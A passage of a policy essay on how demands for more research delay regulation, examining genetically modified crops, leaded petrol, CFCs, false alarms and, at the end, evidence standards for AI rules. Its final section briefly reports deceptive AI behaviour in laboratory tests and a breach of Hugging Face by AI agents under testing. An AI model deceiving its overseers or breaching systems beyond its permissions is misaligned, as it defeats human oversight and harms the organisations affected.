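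This research was quick and useful, and American farmers kept growing Bt maize while it was done. The research could not have ended the European moratorium, because the five governments were waiting mainly for laws on labelling and tracing. The EU passed these in 2003 and approved a genetically modified sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In September 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" by applying a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. The panel also ruled against bans in six countries, because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the products and the bans were not based on an adequate risk assessment.

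The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and it did not stop the EU from requiring approval before sale. A government without enough evidence could refuse an application, approve it with conditions, or adopt a provisional measure and review it later, but it could not leave the application undecided indefinitely.

The ruling changed little in European fields. Farmers there still grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, and most of it is grown in Spain. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, an article on the campaign site GMWatch, attributes the near absence of these crops to opposition from consumers and the market. That is at least partly right. British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999, and faster approvals could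 not have made them buy the crops. But companies also had little reason to develop crops for a market where an application might wait for years. The German firm BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012.

### Britain's split fields

Britain asked whether weedkiller-tolerant crops would leave less food for birds, a narrower question than the rest of Europe asked. Beet, maize and oilseed rape that tolerate a powerful weedkiller let farmers kill weeds more thoroughly, which might leave fewer seeds and insects. In 1999 the industry agreed not to grow such crops commercially until the government had tested this in the Farm Scale Evaluations.

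Researchers used about 60 fields for each crop. They split each field in half and chose at random which half to sow with the modified variety and which with a conventional one. Farmers managed the conventional half as usual and sprayed the modified half with the weedkiller it tolerated. The researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects in both halves, so differences in soil or weather between farms could not explain the results.

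| Crop | Weeds in the modified half | Bees and butterflies | Government position, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | Fewer | Fewer | Oppose approval |
| Spring oilseed rape | Fewer | Fewer butterflies | Oppose approval |
| Maize | More | More at some times of year | Accept, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, more grasses | Fewer | Results not published until 2005 |

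Heard and colleagues reported in 2003 that weeds in the modified halves of beet and spring rape fields shed between a third and a sixth as many seeds as weeds in the conventional halves. In maize fields, weeds in the modified halves shed 87% more seeds than those in the conventional halves.

The maize comparison might soon be out of date, because most farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine or related weedkillers, which the EU was about to ban. A reanalysis in 2004 found that the ban would shrink the advantage of modified maize but not remove it. The trials also tested the weedkillers more than the genetic modification, since a conventionally bred plant that tolerated the same spray would have had much the same effect on wildlife. They did not measure yields or compare either system with organic farming.

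Even so, the trials informed the government's decisions. They addressed a specific question, and their design could have favoured either side. Based on the results, the government decided against beet and spring rape, but in March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted one type of maize on condition that farmers grew it as in the trials or in a way that was no worse for wildlife. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it three weeks later, saying that the conditions and the delays they would cause made an already old variety uneconomic. No company has grown a genetically modified crop commercially in Britain since.

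### The same aubergine in two countries

In South Asia a caterpillar called the fruit and shoot borer ruins a large part of the aubergine crop, and farmers spray heavily against it. The Indian seed company Mahyco produced an aubergine with a Bt gene that kills the caterpillar. India's biotechnology regulator cleared it in October 2009.

Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, then held public meetings in seven cities. In February 2010 he imposed a moratorium until independent studies had established the plant's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". He had some good reasons. The company had supplied much of the safety data, several state governments objected, and India has many local and wild aubergines that might cross with the new one. But he did not say which studies would be enough, who would judge them or when, and the moratorium was still in place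 fifteen years later.

The wait was expensive if the crop worked as its developers expected. Krishna and Qaim estimated in 2008 that the modified hybrids could bring Indian farmers, consumers and seed companies about $108 million a year. Their estimate relied on the company's field trials, whose results may not match those on ordinary farms.

Bangladesh obtained the same gene, and its public agricultural institute bred it into local varieties with seed that farmers could save. The government released four of these varieties in October 2013, at first to only 20 farmers. By 2018, about 27,000 farmers were growing them.

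Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues tested one of these varieties in a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages during the 2017–18 season. Farmers in half the villages received the Bt variety, the rest received the same variety without the gene, and both groups got training. The Bt growers harvested 51% more and spent over a third less on pesticides. Among people who already had ailments consistent with pesticide poisoning, those in the Bt villages were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a symptom of it.

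The trial covered one season in four districts, and the farmers knew which plant they were growing. It still gives much better evidence than company field trials of how the crop performs on real farms. Researchers could run it only because Bangladesh had released the crop. India's moratorium prevented Indian farmers from producing the same evidence, which is another example of the problem of dependent learning.

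India could have used the Bangladeshi results, but they did not meet Ramesh's condition. The trial did not follow the health of people who ate the aubergines or look for the gene in wild plants. Long-term studies of these questions were possible, but there was no agreement on how long they should last or what standard they had to meet, so the moratorium could continue even after good studies.

### What a delay to Golden Rice cost

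Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make infections deadlier. Researchers announced the first version of the rice in 2000, and its supporters have often cited it as the clearest example of a crop that did not reach people who needed it because of caution.

In 2006 Stein, Sachdev and Qaim estimated that the rice would save about 5,500 lives a year in India in a pessimistic case and nearly 40,000 in an optimistic one. They combined survey data on diet and disease with assumptions about how many people would eat the rice and how much of its beta-carotene their bodies would use. The sevenfold range suggests how little was known about the rice's effect when people cooked and ate it at home.

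Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) valued the delay using the kind of reasoning that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had applied to forests. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the Indian government believed the costs of approval were at least $199 million a year. They estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over a decade, or roughly 140,000 a year, which is less than even the pessimistic estimate of 2006 implied.

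Their assumption that the rice was available from about 2000 is much weaker. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. One leading line had disappointing yields in early field trials, so its developers switched to another. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that a popular local rice was stunted and yielded poorly after they bred a version of the trait into it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because it was not ready.

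Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, blamed regulation for much of the delay. Strict rules can slow breeding as well as approval because they make each field trial expensive. Activists also destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. Nobody can divide the delay precisely between these causes, but an estimate that attributes all of it to caution is too high. The harm from the delay also depends on how many of the children at risk would have received vitamin A capsules or fortified food without the rice.

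### Golden Rice in court

The case that research demands kept Golden Rice off the market is clearer from 2018, when regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States assessed it as safe to eat. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety.

On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit. It also stopped a state university from releasing Bt aubergine until the responsible agencies submitted "proof of safety" and showed that they had complied with the law. The judges cited conflicting scientific views about both crops. They found that the government did no active, independent monitoring, that shops would not have to label the aubergines, and that the planting permits never expired.

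The court also found a procedural fault. The law required the local safety committee for a Golden Rice field trial to include an elected official, and in 2017 no member was acting in that role. One member held a seat on a village council, but she had signed as president of a rural women's club. The court held that this invalidated the trial permit and, as a result, the planting permit.

Agencies could easily remedy some of these defects by writing a monitoring plan or repeating an application. The demand for "proof of safety" has the same fault as the 1925 demand that leaded petrol be "conclusively shown" to be harmless, because no study can meet it until someone says how much proof is enough. The judges also invoked a lack of full scientific certainty, a phrase that governments had put in the climate convention to stop uncertainty from delaying protection. Vitamin A deficiency is also a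 threat to health, so restricting Golden Rice is not necessarily the cautious choice for children.

The original order also barred all applications to test, plant or import modified organisms until the agencies had improved their monitoring and risk assessment. This ban would have blocked experiments that could reduce the uncertainty. The government's lawyers objected that it would hamper research, and even the campaigners who had brought the case asked the court to change it, because the country imports modified maize and soya for animal feed. In August 2024, the Inquirer, a Manila newspaper, reported that the court had lifted the wider ban but kept the rest of the ruling.

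PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in effect, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Filipino farmers were meanwhile growing modified maize on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, and it and an industry association ran the event described in that publication.

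### Safety reviews and what they left open

In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the broadest review of modified crops. The review committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease and autism showed no pattern that suggested the crops were a cause. The European Commission had reviewed 130 research projects in 2010 and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones.

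The Academies' committee also reported that weeds had evolved resistance to the weedkiller the crops were engineered to tolerate, which was a serious problem for farmers, and that national data did not show that the crops had made American yields rise any faster. Krimsky and Schwab (2017) found that six of the committee's twenty members had financial conflicts of interest that the report did not disclose. These conflicts are a good reason to check the committee's reasoning, but they would not explain why European reviewers reached similar conclusions on food safety.

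Critics argue that nobody has looked hard enough for slow or subtle health effects. Many feeding studies in animals lasted only about 90 days, and comparing disease rates between whole countries would miss a small increase in a common disease. Where modified food was not labeled, researchers could hardly compare people who ate it with people who did not.

In the Philippine court case, one scientist testified that monitoring makes sense only where the risk assessment has identified a possible harm, since the effort would otherwise do more good elsewhere. A campaigner replied, "If you don't look you won't find." She described "sige-sige" maize, an unlicensed cross between modified maize and a traditional white variety that people in Mindanao eat as a staple. It had spread, and she said regulators took no action when communities reported it. This showed that the authorities could lose track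 of a modified crop, though not that anyone was harmed. Cheap monitoring would also supply a baseline for later studies.

Herbicide use is a separate problem. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist and critic of the industry, estimated in 2012 that weedkiller-tolerant crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use since 1996, while Bt crops had cut insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a crude measure, because some of the herbicides that farmers stopped using were more toxic than the ones they adopted. But by his estimates the two types of crop had opposite effects on pesticide use, so genetically modified crops are too broad a category for a single verdict on their environmental impact.

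### Objections that no safety study could answer

Many people object to modified crops for reasons other than safety. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) quotes an organiser from MASIPAG, a Philippine farmers' network that had also sued over Golden Rice. He raised health and environmental risks but also warned that company-owned seeds could trap small farmers in debt. The network argued that poor nutrition comes from poverty and falling real wages, which a new rice does not address. Even a flawless feeding trial would not answer these objections about debt and poverty.

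In a survey of Americans published in 2016, Scott, Inbar and Rozin found that 64% opposed genetic modification of food, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. Further safety information had almost no value for that group, about 45% of the whole sample, though it could still be highly valuable for everyone else.

The law gave opponents a reason to argue about safety anyway. Under trade rules and the EU's approval procedure, a government could defend a ban far more easily by citing a health or environmental risk than by saying that its voters disliked the crop. This encouraged people to demand studies whose results would not have changed their minds. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of an approved crop for other reasons, such as farm policy or land use, so they no longer needed to dispute the science. Seventeen countries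 soon opted out for their whole territory and two more for part of it.

Other remedies can address particular complaints directly. A label lets shoppers avoid a product without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous. The owners of the Golden Rice patents let farmers in poor countries save and replant the seed for free if they earned less than $10,000 a year from farming. These terms addressed much of the complaint about seed ownership, but the campaign against the rice continued, so ownership was not its only cause. Where a dispute is really about values, as Sarewitz argued the climate dispute is, a vote or a negotiated compromise may do more to resolve it than another trial.

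### Europe's rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing has reopened the question of what should need approval. It can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species, and sometimes no laboratory test can tell the result from a natural mutation. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered such plants.

In November 2019 EU governments asked the European Commission for a study by 30 April 2021. The study, published one day early, concluded that the 2001 law was not suited to some genetically modified plants. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and the 2001 law governs the plants until then. Research accounts for a small part of this delay, since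 the study took less than eighteen months and the proposal, negotiations and preparations will have taken more than seven years.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes are of a kind, size and number that nature or conventional breeding could produce. Once officials verify this, the plant is exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms. Its seed must be labelled, but food made from it does not have to be. All other gene-edited plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and countries can ban farmers from growing them.

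Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. According to the regulation, misuse of weedkiller-tolerant plants can produce resistant weeds or increase spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". This is consistent with the British field trials, but conventionally bred plants with the same trait still face lighter control.

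Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants until there has been "further consideration" of whether the plants fit organic principles. That question is about values as much as biology, and the regulation's explanation gives no date for settling it.

GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that cases against the regulation by the Slovak government and German organic breeders appeared on the EU's judicial website on 23 September 2026. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, an Austrian trade group for food made without genetic modification, welcomed Slovakia's challenge in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), objecting to the loss of labels, traceability and consumer choice. If the regulation survives these challenges, European farmers will be able to plant the simplest gene-edited crops as ordinary varieties ten years after the 2018 ruling.

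## What separates research that helped from research that stalled

In five of the six histories, a product or pollutant stayed in use for most of the time governments spent studying it. The sixth history, India's moratorium on a genetically modified aubergine (column six of the table), is a better test than Europe's pause in approving modified crops, because the European governments were mainly waiting for labelling laws.

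| | Leaded petrol (US) | Smoking (Britain) | CFCs (US, then worldwide) | Acid rain (US) | Climate change (US) | Modified aubergine (India) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1950 | 1974 | 1972 | 1979 | Disputed |
| Official call for study | 1925 | 1954 | 1975 | 1980 | 1980 | 2010 |
| First binding rule | 1973 | 1965 | 1978 | 1990 | 2010 | 2010 (the moratorium) |
| Main control, or approval | 1975–86 | No single measure | 1990 | 1990 law, in force from 1995 | None yet | No approval |
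| Default during study | Off sale for a year, then in use | In use | In use | In use | In use | Off the market |
| Who paid for and controlled the research | Public Health Service, then industry | Medical Research Council, partly with industry money | Public agencies and the National Academy | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Seed company, for much of the safety data |
| Deadline | January 1926, then none | None | Target of January 1978 | Ten years, for the research only | None for a decision | None |
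| Trigger | None | None | Academy's confirmation of the risk | None | None until a 2007 court ruling | None |
| Interim measure | Sales suspended 1925–26 | None | Spray-can ban from 1978 | None | None | Moratorium with no end date |
| Main rival explanation | No federal power to ban | Tobacco tax and a popular habit | Cheap substitutes in spray cans | Cost and coal-state votes | Cost and free-riding | Opposition from state governments |

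The gap between the official call for study and the first binding rule was about 3 years for CFCs, 10 for acid rain, 11 for smoking, 30 for climate change and 48 for leaded petrol. CFCs were the only case in which officials said at the start what would trigger a rule. But spray-can makers also had cheap substitutes, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the short gap.

### Five questions to ask of a call for research

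The differences between the cases suggest five questions:

1. What is allowed meanwhile?
2. Which decision would the answer change?
3. Who controls the data?
4. When does it end?
5. What follows from each result?

None of them sorts the histories perfectly, and the exceptions help to show what each question can and cannot reveal.

Leaded petrol is the best evidence that it matters whether a product can be sold while research continues, because the answer changed partway through. Its makers needed a quick verdict only while the fuel was off sale, and once sales resumed, the public follow-up never happened. India's moratorium on genetically modified aubergine does not fit this pattern. The crop's developer also wanted a quick answer, but no study could meet the minister's condition because he had not defined it.

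A government can also restrict a product without banning it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how American regulators handled nitrites, preservatives that prevent botulism in cured meat but can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar substance to keep the compounds from forming. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of them.

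Britain's farm trials show why it helps to know which decision a study would change. Ministers had to decide on each crop separately, and they used the results to reject two and accept one. But some of the most important findings in these histories came from people with no decision in mind. Clair Patterson was trying to date the earth when he noticed how much lead was around him, and British scientists had measured Antarctic ozone for decades before anyone worried about it. Asking which decision a study would change is therefore a fair test of research offered as a reason to wait, but not of research in general.

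Industry control of the data helps explain why research on leaded petrol stalled, but not why research on acid rain did. The lead industry paid for almost all the research on its product, and a mistaken idea of normal lead levels survived for decades. Federal agencies ran the acid rain programme, but they answered to an administration that opposed new controls. The first assessment came out two years late, with a summary more reassuring than its chapters. Public funding therefore does not guarantee independence. A better test is whether anyone who would dislike the findings can delay or rewrite them, and whether outsiders can check the work. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* argues that research on suspected hazards should extend knowledge instead of repeating earlier studies to verify them. That would have been poor advice for lead, because the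 study most needed was an independent repeat of Robert Kehoe's measurements.

The US Surgeon General's committee on smoking worked to a short timetable, and a law soon followed. The acid rain programme also had an end date, but it was ten years away, so opponents of controls could call any earlier bill premature. A deadline can also be too short, as in 1925, when the lead study was too brief to detect slow harm. When harm takes decades to appear, a government needs a date for reviewing the evidence again as well as a date for the first report. The Montreal Protocol includes review dates, which the 1926 lead report lacked.

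The American response to CFCs and the British response to smoking differ on the last question. The American task force said in advance that agencies should start writing rules if the Academy confirmed the risk. Iain Macleod attached no such commitment to the research on smoking, and when the government accepted in 1957 that smoking caused cancer, little changed. But the Surgeon General's 1964 report did not oblige anyone to act either, and Congress still passed a law. An advance commitment makes inaction harder to defend, but a government that wants to act doesn't need one.

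### Law, substitutes and money

Better-designed research might have changed little in the slow cases, because research mostly adds knowledge of a hazard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes that knowledge from the capacity to control the hazard, which includes legal authority, technical skill and the ability to build political support.

Legal authority matches the timing better than the rival explanations do. US federal officials had no power to ban leaded petrol in 1925, and deep cuts in acid rain needed a new law. Agencies that already had authority moved faster. The Federal Trade Commission ordered cigarette warnings within months of the Surgeon General's report, and the Environmental Protection Agency set the first limits on greenhouse gases from cars three years after the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered them. Britain is the exception. A government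 with a majority in Parliament could have restricted tobacco at any time after 1954, but it waited eleven years.

Another difference is whether affordable substitutes existed, though governments sometimes acted without them. American companies had them for CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, and unleaded petrol spread because new cars needed it. Climate policy lacked them for decades. But in 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC use before any company was ready to sell a replacement for the main refrigerant in large amounts, and a public warning about cigarettes needed no substitute.

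In both quick and slow cases, a few firms or regions stood to bear most of the cost. Their number seems to matter less than whether a powerful one changes sides. General Motors wanted lead out of petrol once its catalytic converters needed unleaded fuel, and DuPont accepted a treaty that would also bind its European competitors. The Midwestern coal states never had a comparable reason to support acid rain controls and had to be outvoted.

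Public revenue helps explain only one of the delays, Britain's on tobacco. Ministers relied on tobacco tax, which gave them a reason to hesitate even after they had accepted the science. No other government in the table depended as heavily on revenue from the product it was studying.

Visible harm is the weakest of the five explanations. Smoking was killing thousands of people a year while British ministers hesitated, and American agencies banned CFC sprays before anyone had seen damage. Even with leaded petrol, the sudden deaths of 1924 led mainly to protection for workers.

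These explanations are hard to separate from the five questions. The American agencies that banned CFC sprays had a trigger, legal authority and cheap substitutes, so nobody can tell from that case how quickly they would have acted with only one.

### What people do when they hear that experts disagree

A call for research might also delay a rule by weakening public support for it. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) tested part of this idea in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans. Hearing about even a small minority of sceptical scientists made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed scientists agreed.

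Other experiments have found weaker effects. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, gave 2,247 Americans findings about climate change, labels on genetically modified food or dangerous machinery, and varied the kind of uncertainty described. Most versions did not significantly change participants' beliefs, trust or intentions. Describing disagreement between experts occasionally had a small negative effect. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, which covers 48 experiments, also found that most of the negative effects came from studies of disagreement.

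*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Hearing that experts disagreed made people's attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.25. If half the public would otherwise support a rule, that shift would lower support to about 45%. Reporting a margin of error had a similar effect (0.15), though only three experiments tested it. Admitting that scientists do not yet know something had no significant effect on attitudes and slightly raised trust.

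That last result matters here because a call for research can convey either that the answer isn't known yet or that experts are divided. On this evidence, an honest admission of ignorance reduces public support for a rule only a little, while a staged dispute may reduce it somewhat more.

Telling people that scientists agree does little to raise support for public action. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. Participants had guessed about 85% on average. The message corrected much of this error, an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, but it changed their own beliefs about the climate by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action. The participants were volunteers,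 and two-thirds had degrees, so they may not represent their countries.

Surveys suggest a stronger link between perceived scientific agreement and support for policy than experiments do. McCright (2013) confirmed in a national American survey that people who think scientists agree about global warming are more likely to support government action. But political orientation influenced both answers, and some people may form a view of the policy first and then judge the scientists accordingly. Expert agreement can also increase support for a technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about expert consensus indirectly increased support for AI research. They did not test support for regulating AI.

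The experiments may understate what a campaign can do, because participants typically read one short message, while cigarette companies repeated theirs for decades. A five-point drop could also decide a close vote. But effects of this size are probably too small to explain delays of ten or thirty years. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute thought doubt was working in politics but failing with the public. Legislators who already dislike a rule may need only a respectable reason to vote against it.

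### Histories chosen for their endings

People arguing about delay usually cite leaded petrol, cigarettes, CFCs, acid rain and climate change, because all five proved dangerous. In these cases, nearly every year of waiting looks like a mistake. The list leaves out cases where a government asked for more study, learned that a product was harmless and left it alone, because few people write histories of false alarms.

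The best-known collection has the same bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, first published in 2001, describes fourteen hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs, and examines whether earlier action could have reduced the damage at a lower cost. Hansen and Tickner report that the collection's editors invited industry representatives to submit cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged. The agency therefore included Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms in the second volume.

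The European Environment Agency argued that the costs of prevention are immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. This is true of a product that is already on sale, but not of one that has never reached the market. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. One of its examples is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Opponents of small outdoor experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because of their opposition.

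### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called over-regulation, and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had taken a measure such as a ban, restriction or label against a suspected risk, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. A decision to study the risk further did not count as a measure. For evidence, they relied first on international expert reviews, then on national ones, and on individual studies where there was no review.

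| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy brought a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics had listed acid rain, ozone loss and global warming as false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner were right to reject those claims. The pair upheld four claims of false alarm, about saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and a disease of maize. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it does not cause bladder cancer in people. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated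 bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiated spices until 1983, although expert reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

The other two were not restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize to guard against a blight, which did not return in force. In 1976, after twelve soldiers caught a new strain of swine flu and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated, and six of those patients had died.

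One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have been an if-then commitment. Officials rejected the idea because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to, since only about half of the available doses were used in the 1957 epidemic. An if-then commitment is useful only if the response can still work once the condition is met. Hansen and Tickner conclude that more research could not have prevented any of the four errors. Their own account of swine flu gives reason to doubt this, because a British team had already infected six volunteers with the virus, seen only minor symptoms in four, and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

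### Why four may be too few

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to how the study's original version, published that year, decided that a risk was real. In his view, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could class a harmless product as a real risk, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

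The count of false alarms could be much too low, because 32 cases are undecided. If regulators had acted in all 32 and every risk turned out to be imaginary, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. That assumption is extreme, but the undecided cases include genetically modified crops and the question of whether Bt maize endangers monarch butterflies, which American researchers had largely settled by 2001.

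Their definition also leaves out rules that are far too strict for a small but real risk. Nuclear power is the most important example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected radiation deaths from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania at zero, and the deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 at 13,200. Reactors can fail, but if fear of them kept coal plants running, caution may have killed many people. Hansen and Tickner reply that American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, largely for financial reasons. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in American reactor construction costs to safety oversight, so the two explanations may overlap.

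The figure of 4 out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that met a strict definition of a false alarm, not the error rate of precaution. To learn how often precautionary rules are mistaken, researchers would have to start with a list of such rules, including those nobody complained about. Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards also needs a similar count of missed hazards, which *Late lessons* can't supply because it is a set of chosen examples.

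### How much six cases can prove

A single case can disprove a general rule. The history of CFCs disproves the claim that calls for research always cause long delays, and that of acid rain disproves the claim that public funding and a deadline are enough to prevent them. A case can also show how a delay came about, especially when one condition changes and most others stay the same, as when leaded petrol went back on sale in 1926. But six cases cannot show how often calls for research delay action, or how many years a trigger saves.

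Chance alone could easily produce a convincing pattern. Suppose three of six cases were quick and three slow, and a feature with no influence on speed was present in exactly three. The probability that those three are the quick ones is 1 in 20. With ten such features, one for each of the five questions and five rival explanations, the probability that at least one matches perfectly is about 40%. The real risk of a false pattern is higher, because the questions come from the same histories that seem to confirm them.

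The cases are not independent either. Four of them depended on one American statute, the Clean Air Act, so the apparent importance of legal authority may partly reflect how that law was written. Five come from the United States or Britain, both rich democracies with active courts and newspapers.

A better study would choose its cases before looking at how they ended. Mazur came closer to this in *True warnings and false alarms*, which examines 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects including fluoridation and nuclear tests, to find which features visible at the time distinguished the true ones. A similar study of calls for research would list every study that a legislature or agency ordered in a given period, then record how many led to a decision, how long each took and how many of the decisions held up.

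## How much evidence AI rules should wait for

Nobody can choose artificial intelligence as a case because of how it turned out, since the outcome is still unknown. Governments have to decide now how much evidence to require before they regulate AI. Their expert advisers disagree about what is already happening, what will happen next and which harms matter most.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published before December 2025 on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries. The table gives its findings on five risks.

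| Risk | What the evidence shows | What remains uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Criminals already use AI for all three | How common and how serious the cases are |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far practical obstacles still stop a novice |
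| Jobs | Signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some occupations, no overall effect | How many jobs will go, and how many new ones will appear |
| Loss of control | Deceptive behaviour in laboratory tests | Whether AI will become able to escape control, and whether it would |

Better data could settle some of these disputes. Nobody has good statistics on fraud committed with AI, for example, but governments could collect them. The dispute about loss of control, however, is mostly about the future. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They trace the disagreement to different forecasts of what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

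They judged that the AI systems of 2025 could not cause such a loss of control. Newer evidence has made the question less hypothetical but has not settled it. Some of it comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly set up. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concerns a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Yoshua Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

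Prominent computer scientists disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, half gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared such a catastrophe. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates researchers' concern.

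Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts still fell far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was imminent.

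More research may not resolve experts' disagreement soon. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, brought together 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

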